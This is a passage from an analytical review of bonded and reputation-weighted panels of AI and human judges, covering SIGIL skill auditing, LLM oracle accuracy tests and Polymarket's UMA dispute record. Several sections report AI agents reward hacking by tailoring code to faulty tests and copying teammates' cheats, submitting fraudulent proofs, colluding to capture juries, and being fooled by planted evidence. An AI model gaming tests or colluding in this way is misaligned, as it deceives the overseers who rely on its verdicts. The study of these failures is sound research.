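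An auditor earns 6 units for voting with the panel's decision. One that votes against it may lose 8 units, with a probability that depends on its reputation r, a running average of how often it has agreed with the panel:

chance of slashing = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

The 2025 paper sets p_min at 20% and p_max at 50%. The 2026 paper raises p_min to 35% because 20% violates a condition of the theorem behind the scheme.

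Both papers assume that programs never err, that language models err 5% of the time and are never hostile, and that human experts err 30% of the time, with up to 10% of them hostile. The payoff rule covers only the human auditors. The model therefore omits AI operators that take bribes, which are the main reason for requiring a bond.

At the highest slashing rate, an honest human auditor expects to earn 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote, and an auditor who always votes wrongly expects to lose 4. Over a day of 1,440 votes, Huang and colleagues put the chance that the honest auditor fails to make a profit below 10⁻⁸⁰. The chance is this small because the calculation adds up 1,440 independent votes with an average profit of 3 units, and it is only as reliable as that average.

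An auditor that always votes wrongly is also an easy opponent. A corrupt auditor would more likely vote honestly most of the time and sell an occasional vote. An honest vote earns 7 units more than a wrong one, so any bribe above 7 units is worth taking. An auditor that sells one vote in ten still earns 2.3 units per vote before counting the bribes. Even an auditor that flips a coin earns 1 unit per vote, so these payoffs do not explain why the 2025 paper's simulated profit curves show guessers losing money.

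The average of 3 units also assumes that the panel is always right, since only then does an auditor who is right 70% of the time agree with it 70% of the time. Dropping this assumption changes which auditors do best. Consider a panel of five human experts, where a step needs four votes to pass. With 10% of experts hostile, a randomly chosen member votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance that at least four of five do so is

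5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

so the panel passes only 39% of sound steps. The 2026 paper gives 84.7% for this example, but its own formula yields 39%.

The table compares average earnings per vote when 80% of steps are sound, all stakes are equal and the slashing rate is at its highest.

| Auditor's policy | If the panel is always right | If five fallible experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each step, errs 30% of the time | 3.0 | 2.4 |
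| Approves everything | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects everything | −2.0 | 4.7 |
| Flips a coin | 1.0 | 2.6 |

In both columns, auditors can earn more without reading. If the panel is always right, approving everything pays best. Huang and colleagues recognise this danger and propose planting errors to catch auditors who approve everything. They estimate that 70% to 85% of steps are sound. They expect such auditors to lose their reputation over time, but under the formula it would settle at 0.70 to 0.85, at least as high as an honest expert's. If the panel consists of fallible experts, rejecting everything pays almost twice as much as reading, and flipping a coin pays slightly more than reading.

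The rule works much better with accurate judges. If it applied to five AI judges that each err independently 5% of the time, an honest judge would earn about 5.5 units per vote, and one that approved everything would earn about 3.9. Independence is doubtful, for the reasons given in the last section. Huang and colleagues accept that language models may make similar mistakes and suggest drawing auditors from different model families, but their guarantees do not account for shared errors.

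### Flipping a fifth of the votes

The 2025 paper also tests panels on real model output, with no money at stake. It uses 200 reasoning samples in which the correctness of each step is known, and simulates corruption by reversing some of the auditors' votes.

| Method | Accuracy with no votes flipped | With 10% flipped | With 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| Majority vote of AI judges | 68.7% | 64.9% | 61.4% |
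| Best single AI judge | 67.7% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

In the figures Huang and colleagues report, TRUST's lead over a majority vote shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0 as corruption increases, although they write that it widens. At the highest corruption rate, the reported spread in TRUST's accuracy is plus or minus 3.8 points, so the remaining lead could easily be chance.

The single judge's decline follows from arithmetic alone. If a judge is right 67.7% of the time and someone reverses a fifth of its votes at random, it will be right 0.8 × 67.7 + 0.2 × 32.3 = 60.6% of the time, almost exactly the reported figure. Random flips are also a mild form of attack, because a briber would concentrate on the one step that decides the case.

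Two smaller tests complicate the argument for panels. In one, on 200 questions, TRUST judged 34.1% of the reasoning correctly, compared with 60.9% for a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. Huang and colleagues still prefer the panel because GPT-OSS-20B was strongly biased towards its own reasoning. In the other, 15 doctoral students worked alongside AI auditors on ten school-level maths problems. The mixed panel scored 0.89 on F1, a measure out of 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and the students alone scored 0.77. But variants of TRUST that divided the text at random or into fixed lengths scored only 0.40, so on this tiny sample, how the text was divided mattered more than having a panel.

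### Six hundred rounds of voting

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system for vetting "skills", the packages of instructions and code that AI agents load to do particular tasks. Auditors examine each skill with a tool of their choice, such as a language model or a code scanner, and vote on whether it is safe. SIGIL weights their votes by reputation. Shen and colleagues rejected weighting by stake because it would let a rich attacker dominate, so auditors' deposits serve only to deter fake accounts and to pay penalties. A skill needs 60% of the weighted vote to pass, and an auditor who votes against the panel's decision loses twice the base reward.

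In the main simulation, 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors start with 100 credits each. Five of the 20 vote in each of 600 rounds, gaining 0.56 credits for a correct vote and losing 1.12 for an incorrect one. Each auditor votes 150 times on average, so the expected final balance for each type is roughly 100 credits plus 150 times its average change per vote.

| Auditor | Average gain per vote | Predicted final balance | Simulated final balance |
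|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.56 | 184 | 189 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.22 | 134 | 148 |
| Malicious, right half the time | −0.28 | 58 | 35 |
| Malicious, right 30% of the time | −0.62 | 8 | 0 |

The simulation adds little to this arithmetic beyond random variation. Auditors who vote correctly make money because the program has the right answers and pays for votes that match them, which a real panel could not do.

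The simulation also leaves out SIGIL's rule that rewards rise with reputation but penalties do not, and pays everyone as if they had the maximum reputation. Under that rule, a newcomer with a reputation of 100 out of 1,000 earns a tenth of the base reward for a correct vote but pays the full penalty for a wrong one. An auditor who is right 80% of the time needs a reputation of 500 to break even, and this group reached only 327 in the simulation. They would finish with roughly 80 credits instead of 148. An auditor who was always right would still make a profit, but the scheme would slowly drive out honest auditors who are only moderately accurate.

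Shen and colleagues used simulated auditors to look for a suitable penalty for wrong verdicts. At 1.5 times the base reward, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made money. At four times the reward, those who were right 80% of the time lost about 65 credits over 600 rounds. They chose twice the reward, which suits this pool of auditors but might not suit a pool facing harder cases.

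SIGIL's protection against bribery is largely assumed. Shen and colleagues conclude that honesty is the only equilibrium even if developers can offer bribes, but they analyse a single vote in which the other 19 auditors are truthful, and they assume that a rational briber pays less than the penalty. With the simulation's figures, no bribe can then exceed 1.12 credits, however much a malicious skill could steal.

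### Colluders who wait

Shen and colleagues separately simulate an attack by newly created accounts, in which honest auditors vote against a malicious skill and malicious auditors vote for it. In 20,000 trials for each setting, the skill passed a panel of five 0.18% of the time when 30% of auditors were malicious, and 0.84% when 40% were. New accounts' votes carry so little weight that these accounts have to fill almost the whole panel to approve the skill.

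Patient attackers would do much better. They could vote correctly on ordinary skills until their reputation matched that of the honest auditors, and then collude on the skill they were targeting. All votes would then weigh the same, so three colluders on a panel of five could decide the verdict. If the draws are independent, a panel would have at least three colluders 16% of the time when 30% of the pool is malicious, and 32% when 40% is.

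If colluders held most of the weight in the pool, repeated voting would hardly ever expose them. SIGIL allows a later re-audit that can reverse the first vote and slash the bonds of those who approved the skill, but this helps only if the second panel is better than the first.

Detection also depends on the kind of check. In one test, SIGIL blocked all 250 altered skills by comparing each file's hash with that of the approved version. This is expected, since any change to a file changes its hash. The same check would miss a skill that was already malicious when the panel approved it, and finding those skills takes judgement. On 1,079 real skills, an equally weighted vote among six auditing methods was right 97.6% of the time, against 96.0% for the best single method. Shen and colleagues caution that scanners helped to select and label the skills, so the labels were not fully independent of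 the methods under test.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) depends even more on the assumption of an honest majority. It proposes an economy of AI agents that belong to different people. The agents post stakes and vote on rules, software carries out the rules, and humans settle disputes. Penalties extend to each agent's owner. Ruan and Zhang set out a pre-registered experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. They argue that the whole group will behave well if each owner keeps their own agent well behaved and most owners are reasonable. An unreasonable majority could write the everyday rules to suit itself, although only humans can change the founding contracts.

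### What voters would need to be paid

Liu and colleagues' simulation uses data from 3,029 Polymarket questions challenged before June 2026. For each question, they calculate the required stake from its open interest and UMA's 65% threshold, as described earlier. They then compare it with the amount staked at the time by UMA's voters, who were token holders, not AI judges.

Voting records don't show what it costs to check an answer, so Liu and colleagues simulate three average costs. They use 20 cents for a quick check with an AI agent, $1 for about five minutes of human work and $4 for about twenty minutes. For each market, they draw individual costs 1,000 times and calculate the smallest reward that would attract enough stake.

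In 99% of the markets with enough stake available, the reward needed was no more than about $20, $120 or $480, depending on the cost of checking. A single forfeited UMA bond, typically $750, would cover the highest of these. In this model the reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking, so the three figures are the same result scaled to different costs. The reward stays low because one large voter can often secure a market alone.

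Securing several markets at once costs more. Liu and colleagues grouped the questions into 401 batches by voting round and used a more cautious method to set rewards. At the middle cost, half of the batches needed about $13 or less, but covering 99% of them took about $1,000. At the highest cost, covering 99% took about $4,000.

The 99% figure leaves out the 24 markets that UMA's whole pool of stake was too small to secure. They are less than 1% of the sample, but they would have been the most attractive to attack because the potential gain was largest relative to the stake. No reward could have fixed this, because the necessary stake did not exist. The problem worsened after 2025 as the dollar value of the staked tokens fell. A market with $5 million in open interest would need about $7.7 million in stake, and on some dates in the data UMA's voters had less than that.

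The low rewards depend on leaving out other costs, such as the returns voters give up while their stake is locked. In the earlier example, a market needs $1 million in stake, which the simulation locks for 48 hours after settlement. At the annual returns on staked ether cited earlier, 4.7% to 7.4%, locking that stake costs $258 to $405, although voters who keep their tokens staked anyway would ask for less.

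The model leaves out honest error, which matters far more. Suppose one voter stakes the whole $1 million, gets the answer wrong 1% of the time and loses the full stake each time. Its expected loss is $10,000, so a reward of a few hundred dollars would not persuade it to take part. With the 5% error rate that Huang and colleagues assume for language models, the expected loss is $50,000. An AI agent may cut the cost of checking to 20 cents, but if it makes even slightly more mistakes than a careful human, the voter who relies on it will need a larger reward.

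## Controlled tests of AI judges and of agents under sanctions

Those simulations used error rates chosen by their designers and generally treated the judges' mistakes as independent. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured both the error rates and whether mistakes were independent. Kota put 1,189 questions to three language models and compared their answers with the outcomes declared by Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market whose staff settle each question. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. All three read the same file of up to ten web sources, then answered yes or no and stated their confidence, with no money at stake.

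### How often AI judges err together

DeepSeek, the best of the three, was right 82.42% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 82.93%, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised it to 83.43%. The weighted panel thus got 12 more of the 1,189 questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this gain significant, but the reported significance tests compare the panel designs only with each other, not with DeepSeek alone. Three models with this accuracy would be right about 91% of the time by majority vote if their mistakes were independent.

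The models' errors were far from independent, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. DeepSeek got 209 questions wrong, and Llama got 77% of those wrong too. If their errors had been unrelated, Llama would have gotten about 19% of them wrong.

Some of this overlap came from the shared file. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all three models answered no, and all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Judges who searched separately might have avoided that mistake. Separate searches would not have helped with another question, which asked whether a budget law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.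 Kota gives examples of both types of failure but does not count them, so it is unclear how much of the correlation would remain if the judges gathered their own evidence. In a contract dispute, though, they would usually all read the same file.

If operators had posted bonds on these answers and lost them whenever the other two models both disagreed with theirs, 42% of the penalties would have fallen on the only judge with the correct answer. The panel split on 211 questions, and the dissenter was right on 89 of them. The rule would also have penalized only 122 of the models' 642 wrong answers. More than half of the wrong answers came from the 114 questions that all three models got wrong, where no operator would have lost a bond.

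The same rule is better at catching a single bribed judge. If the operator of the OpenAI model had taken bribes to give the wrong answer every time, DeepSeek and Llama would have outvoted it on about 77% of the questions. But those two disagreed on about 110 questions (9%), where the bribed vote would have decided the verdict and the honest judge with the right answer would have lost its bond. A briber who ran both models in advance could find these questions and pay for one vote instead of two.

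### Debate and doubtful cases

In a second design, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. This panel was right only 76.11% of the time, answering about 81 fewer questions correctly than the ordinary majority vote. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken arguments won over models that were right at first. The figures don't support that explanation, because the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better.

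Most of the loss in accuracy came before the models had read each other's reasoning. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the design without debate. Kota used separate prompts for the debating models, which might explain the difference. The result is therefore weak evidence against appeals in which AI judges see each other's arguments.

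Sending doubtful cases to humans worked much better than either method of combining votes. Kota sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
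| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

A platform that automatically settled only the unanimous, high-confidence questions would cover 47% of the total. By the formula for honest error, an honest operator that ran Kota's best panel on every question would need about 20 cents in fees for every dollar of bribe that the bond must deter, nearly four times the 5.3 cents in the earlier example. On the unanimous, high-confidence questions alone, it would need 2.2 cents. The required fee also varies by subject. The panel erred on 7% of sports questions and 42% of questions about companies, so the operator would need 8 cents for sports and 72 cents for companies, although the company figure is based on only 50 questions.

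These savings may not carry over to a live court. Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy, and nobody was trying to mislead the models. A freelancer who planted a convincing web page might get a wrong verdict that was unanimous and confident enough to bypass human review. Kota lists planted evidence as future work. People would also have to decide the other 626 questions, on which the AI majority was right only 69% of the time.

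### Agreement with a vote

Kota's answer key came from the staff of a regulated exchange. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used disputed Polymarket questions, which UMA's token holders settle by vote. They gave 259 of these questions to five models with web access, asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's outcome 89.58% of the time. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it slightly less often, GPT-4o 78% of the time, and a version of GPT-4o built for searching 71%.

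A model that matches UMA's outcome has agreed with the token holders, who may have been wrong. If they are wrong in 5% of yes-or-no disputes, a model that agrees with them 89.58% of the time could be right anywhere from 84.58% to 94.58% of the time, depending on how many of their mistakes it shares. The measure also fails in the cases where an AI judge would be most useful. If a large holder had captured a vote, a model that gave the correct answer would count as wrong.

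Agreement is still worth measuring if a scheme pays judges for voting with the majority, because it predicts their income. Wen and colleagues told the models in the prompt to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a web search could still have returned later reports and raised their scores. They also compared the scores only with chance, which is a low standard if most disputes end the same way, because a rule such as "always answer no" might have done well too.

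The repeated runs indicate how reliable it is to check a model by running it again. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets, but GPT-4o did so in 64%. These figures suggest that two honest runs of GPT-4o would contradict each other in about a quarter of the disputes, compared with under 3% for Qwen Max. An operator of GPT-4o would be taking a serious risk if it could lose its bond because a second run gave a different answer.

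Wen and colleagues also had models predict from a question's rules whether anyone would dispute it. On a set where half the questions had led to a dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. A platform that wanted to require larger bonds for contentious questions would therefore struggle to identify them in advance from their wording.

### The oracle companies' own tests

Chainlink and UMA have both built AI resolvers. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system using GPT-4o was right on 89.30% of 1,660 Polymarket questions. Chainlink chose only markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, which tend to attract more press coverage and should be easier to research. According to Kota, accuracy was 99.7% on sports but about 84% on politics, and Chainlink did not exclude events that the model might have seen in training. Chainlink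 graded the answers against Polymarket's recorded outcomes, as Wen and colleagues did in their study.

The accuracy of UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot is less certain. Kota cites the same UMA article for a figure of about 90% in one place and about 78% in another, with up to 95% on objective events. The bot is UMA's second attempt at an AI resolver. A solver researches the question, and an overseer program sends the answer back if it relies too much on inference. The bot then posts a public recommendation on every proposal. UMA (2025) describes it as shadowing human proposers "without putting capital at risk". The bot therefore tests an AI resolver without a bond, although UMA requires bonds from the humans it shadows.

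All these results come from older models, and current ones would probably score higher, especially if they could look up a share price instead of reading old forecasts. Higher accuracy would not make their mistakes independent, though. If two models were each right 95% of the time and their errors still had a correlation of 0.6, the second would be wrong in 62% of the cases that the first got wrong. A majority vote among such models would correct few of their mistakes.

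### Juries that expel cheats

Experiments on sanctions have used newer models, but the penalty has usually been expulsion rather than a fine. Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026) gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, most of them running versions of Gemini 4. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify proofs. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

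Without any governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. When agents could report each other and juries could impose sanctions, the juries had every fraudulent proof retracted and every offender expelled, without punishing any honest agents. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other. This is the most encouraging result so far for AI judges that impose penalties, but the conditions were unusually favorable because a jury can settle a dispute over a Lean proof by running the checker. No such program exists for a dispute over whether a website looks professional.

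The system failed when dishonest agents made up about half the population and acted together. They took over the juries and used them to expel honest agents. A jury drawn at random from a population that is half dishonest will have a dishonest majority half the time, and each wrongful expulsion raises the coalition's chance of controlling the next jury. If juries have five members and the coalition expels 20 of the 50 honest agents, its share of the population rises from 50% to 62.5% and its chance of controlling a jury from 50% to 72%. Slashing could have the same effect on a stake-weighted panel, since it takes voting power from the minority and in many schemes gives it to the majority.

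According to EconoTimes, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better than juries of peers. An online court could likewise draw its reviewers from outside the pool of operators, though it would then have to decide who appoints them.

A dishonest administrator can do similar damage without a coalition. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society in which AI agents belonged to three organisations and could report each other's crimes. The rules worked under an honest central host, but when the host cheated, the honest organisations suffered 32 crimes and 55 sanctions against innocent agents, compared with none in the other three conditions. The honest organisations' agents did not retaliate. A bond does not protect its owner in such a system, because whoever controls the record of offences also controls whose bond is slashed.

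AI juries may also respond to how a penalty is presented. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents shared a simulated fishery, wrote laws for it in code and voted on them after seeing a preview of each law's effects. They passed the same exile law 8% of the time when the preview immediately named the member who would have to leave, and 55% when the removal would come only in a future crisis. A panel of AI judges might likewise approve a strict slashing rule and then refuse to apply it to a particular operator, which would be a reason to make penalties automatic.

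### Copying a cheat after its rejection

Punishing one judge is supposed to deter others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a similar effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent that followed these rules was in much the same position as a judge who has the right answer but expects to be outvoted.

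Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated. Agents working alone with no example to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions added that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In a comparison group of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. If AI judges respond the same way, telling them that their pay depends on agreeing with the majority could lead them to predict the vote instead of reading the file.

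Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly every agent that saw a cheat also saw that it had been rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the record shows them how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass. The second reason applies even when the cheat is labelled "rejected".

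The next operator of a bonded court could therefore learn what to try from a public record of slashed verdicts. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps. That is difficult on a blockchain, which keeps everything, but a court could store the arguments elsewhere and publish only the result.

In one experiment, some agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized". The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reversal, because the line reported both. The line also didn't state the size of the penalty, and the agents had no deposit of their own to lose.

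Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A second warning also helped: in teams that saw an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. This is an argument for a challenge window, though it is unclear whether AI judges would treat a provisional verdict as already accepted.

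The spread of cheating also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found the opposite, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator could not safely assume from one test that a model would resist copying in the operator's own court.

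### The size of the penalty

Two other studies look at sanctions with defined consequences. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies penalties from a public rulebook to language models that collude in a simulated market and compares the result with an ungoverned market. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) has 18 agents trade for 200 rounds under eight different sets of rules. One set includes a complaints court, where a victim pays 1 unit to file, a guilty defendant pays 5, and the victim receives 3. A false complaint costs the filer another 2. If the court keeps the filing fee, complaining is worthwhile only for a victim with more than a 60% chance of winning. Because these amounts are fixed, the study can compare a court with other institutions but can't compare fines of different sizes.

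None of these experiments varies the size of a stated fine or deposit and measures how often an AI judge gives a correct or honest verdict. This is the central gap in the evidence, because the theory of bonded verdicts depends on the amount at risk. The tests of AI judges used no bonds, and the tests of sanctions did not vary the size of the penalty.

Such an experiment would have to distinguish the model from its operator. A model that keeps no memory between cases can't learn from a penalty, and *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases run by AI agents, treats sanctions on such agents as a way to contain harm, not to deter it. A model could still react to a sentence in its prompt about a $5,000 bond. But if that sentence improved its verdicts, any operator could add it without posting a bond, so the improvement wouldn't be a reason to require one. Wording alone can also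 change behavior greatly, as in Rehm's fishery, where one sentence of framing could raise the agents' rate of self-removal from 2.5% to 91%.

A more useful experiment would therefore test operators. Researchers could give people, or AI agents managing a budget, a choice between a cheap model and an expensive one, have them judge cases with known answers, and vary both the size of the bond and the chance that a verdict is checked. They would also offer bribes to some operators. The results would show whether larger bonds led operators to pay for the better model and turn down bribes, or to avoid hard cases and copy the most common answer. The experiment would need many cases because the likely effects are small compared with the noise. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 18% to 15%, researchers would need about 2,400 independent cases for each size of bond,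 twice as many as Kota used in total.

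## The record of disputes on Polymarket

Nobody has run that experiment on operators, but Polymarket has used UMA's bonded, stake-weighted votes to settle bets since 2022. Most of the voters are people, so the record is weak evidence of how accurate AI judges would be. It is better evidence of how voters behave when penalties are small and outside bets are large, which are payoffs the operator of an AI judge would also face.

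### From proposal to vote

When the outcome of a market seems clear, a proposer submits an answer to UMA with a bond, typically $750. A disputer has to post an equal bond within the challenge window, which is usually two hours.

A first dispute only resets the question, and the contract waits for a new proposal, so a single careless objection can't hold up a market for days. Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed these steps from blockchain records in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* and found that the median wait for a new proposal was 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the system. If someone disputes that proposal too, UMA's token holders decide.

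In a large market these bonds do little to deter traders. If a trader holds losing shares that would pay $100,000 under the opposite answer, disputing twice puts $1,500 at risk and is profitable on average when the chance of success is above about 1.5%. A trader whose losing shares would pay $10,000 gains on average from proposing the wrong answer if there is more than a 7% chance that nobody will object in time.

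According to UMA's *Voting*, token holders have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it. UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting system introduced in 2023, which at launch required votes from at least 5 million tokens. A verdict also needs the agreement of 65% of all staked tokens, so not voting has the same effect as voting against an answer. If a fifth of the staked tokens aren't voted, an answer needs about 81% of the votes cast.

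A question that misses either threshold moves to the next round, and under the launch rules it can be deleted after four such moves. Polymarket Guide, an archived handbook for traders, adds that Polymarket can step in if the delay is causing problems, so a deadlock can return the decision to Polymarket even though it wanted outsiders to decide.

Voters lose 0.1% of their stake each time they vote against the winning answer or miss a vote. The forfeited tokens go to the voters who chose the winning answer, so traders who lose money on a bad verdict get none of them. Stakers also share about 5.7 million new tokens a year, however they vote, and can withdraw their stake after a seven-day wait.

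These penalties are tiny compared with the bets. In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, Devor (2026) put the price of a UMA token at 51 cents and the value of all the tokens at roughly $46 million. At that price, a voter with a million staked tokens, worth $510,000, loses $510 for a wrong vote. If every token were staked and used to vote wrongly, the total penalty would be about $46,000.

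The π/α condition gives a sense of the shortfall. If a wrong answer is worth $650,000 to an attacker and slashing takes only 0.1% of the attacker's stake, the total stake has to be

$650,000 / (0.65 × 0.001) = $1 billion

Even that assumes somebody slashes the attackers after they win, which UMA's rules do not provide for. UMA's stake was too small to secure the 24 markets even under a far easier test, in which attackers would lose everything they voted with.

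UMA chose the 0.1% penalty so that someone who staked and never voted would lose about as much as staking earned, based on how often votes had taken place in the past. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. Missing all of them, at 0.1% each, would cost a voter about 30% of their stake in one month. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 118 hours, or about three working weeks. The obvious way to avoid both the penalty and the work is to vote on everything, read very little and follow somebody who seems to know the answer.

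### How often anyone objects

Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended a larger dataset to 1 September 2026. That dataset contains 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals. Polymarket also told Devor what share of its markets had led to a UMA vote over the previous twelve months.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
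|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | Disputes per proposal, earlier snapshot | 1.01% |
| Jia and colleagues | Disputes per proposal, to September 2026 | 0.20% |
| Polymarket, quoted by Devor | Markets reaching a vote, year to May 2026 | 0.21% |

These figures don't quite agree. If a market needs two disputes to reach a vote, and 0.21% of markets reach one, there must be at least 0.42 disputes per hundred markets, twice the rate in Jia and colleagues' data. The figures cover different periods and probably also use different definitions of a market. Still, disputes are rare on any of these measures.

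Disputes are nevertheless becoming more numerous. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets had triggered disputes in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier. The rate of disputes can fall while the number rises because Polymarket lists far more markets than before. If most of the new markets are about a price or a score, the rate would fall even if nobody involved had become more accurate.

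Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data arose because somebody had proposed an answer before the time specified in the market's rules. Voters can settle such a dispute just by comparing two dates. Correcting hundreds of these errors does not show that the system would get a hard question right when a large holder wanted the wrong answer.

The 0.2% figure is the share of markets that traders disputed, not an error rate, because it leaves out wrong answers that nobody disputed. If 100,000 markets settle, traders dispute 200 of them, and 1% of the rest are wrong, there would be 998 undisputed wrong answers, about five times the number of disputes.

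People also have good reasons not to object. A successful disputer normally recovers the bond and takes half of the proposer's, so somebody without a bet risks $750 to gain $375. Disputing is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. Traders with small bets would gain more from a correction but may not want to risk the bond. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes a man in British Columbia who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. When Israel made a truce with the Lebanese government, some traders argued that it counted. He would have had to post a bond larger than his whole bet to dispute a proposal himself.

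A disputer also has to predict the vote. A trader who is certain that a proposal is wrong may still not post the $750 bond, because the large token holders seem likely to uphold the proposal. Distrust of the voters would then lower the dispute rate.

The dispute rate also doesn't show how much money is involved. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that traders were disputing whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. This market counts the same as one with a few hundred dollars in it.

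A proper accuracy check would have people with no bets on the markets research the answers to a random sample of undisputed ones. If they checked 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Larger markets would need a separate sample, since they are the ones worth manipulating.

### Three contested markets

The Ukraine minerals market is the clearest case of a wrong verdict. Traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, and trading volume reached about $7 million. In March somebody proposed resolving the market to Yes, although no qualifying agreement existed. Other traders challenged the proposal, but the market still resolved to Yes. Liu and colleagues use the case to motivate their design, because the evidence against Yes was public.

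One UMA holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Because a result needed 65%, holders of roughly another 40% had to agree. Some traders accused the large holder of manipulating the result to win a bet. Others blamed UMA's regular large voters, saying that most of them didn't trade on Polymarket and had simply voted badly.

If the first version is right, a few million dollars of trading was enough to make the vote worth corrupting. If the second is right, voters with nothing to gain from a false answer still chose one, as Buterin had warned they could. In either case, voters who correctly chose No lost 0.1% of their stake to those who chose Yes under the slashing rule. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds.

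Devor describes another market in which Polymarket announced that UMA had got the resolution wrong and refunded traders. The company therefore acts as a kind of higher authority, but only when it chooses to, and UMA's rules give it no power to take the stake of those who voted wrongly. UMA does have an emergency procedure that bypasses the vote, but it is designed for technical failures such as a breakdown in the sealed-vote system.

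It is much less clear that anybody was wrong in the Zelensky suit market, where traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. The crypto news site The Defiant puts the market's size at $237 million. In June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, many traders disagreed, and the token holders eventually settled on No.

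Reasonable people could disagree about whether the jacket was a suit, and larger stakes would not have made the answer clearer. Eigen Labs' proposed rule slashes only for faults that all reasonable observers would recognise, so under it nobody should have paid a penalty. UMA's low rate limited the harm to honest voters who thought it was a suit, since they lost only a thousandth of their stake. Losing a bond large enough to deter someone with a million dollars bet on the outcome would have ruined such a voter, who may not have made a mistake.

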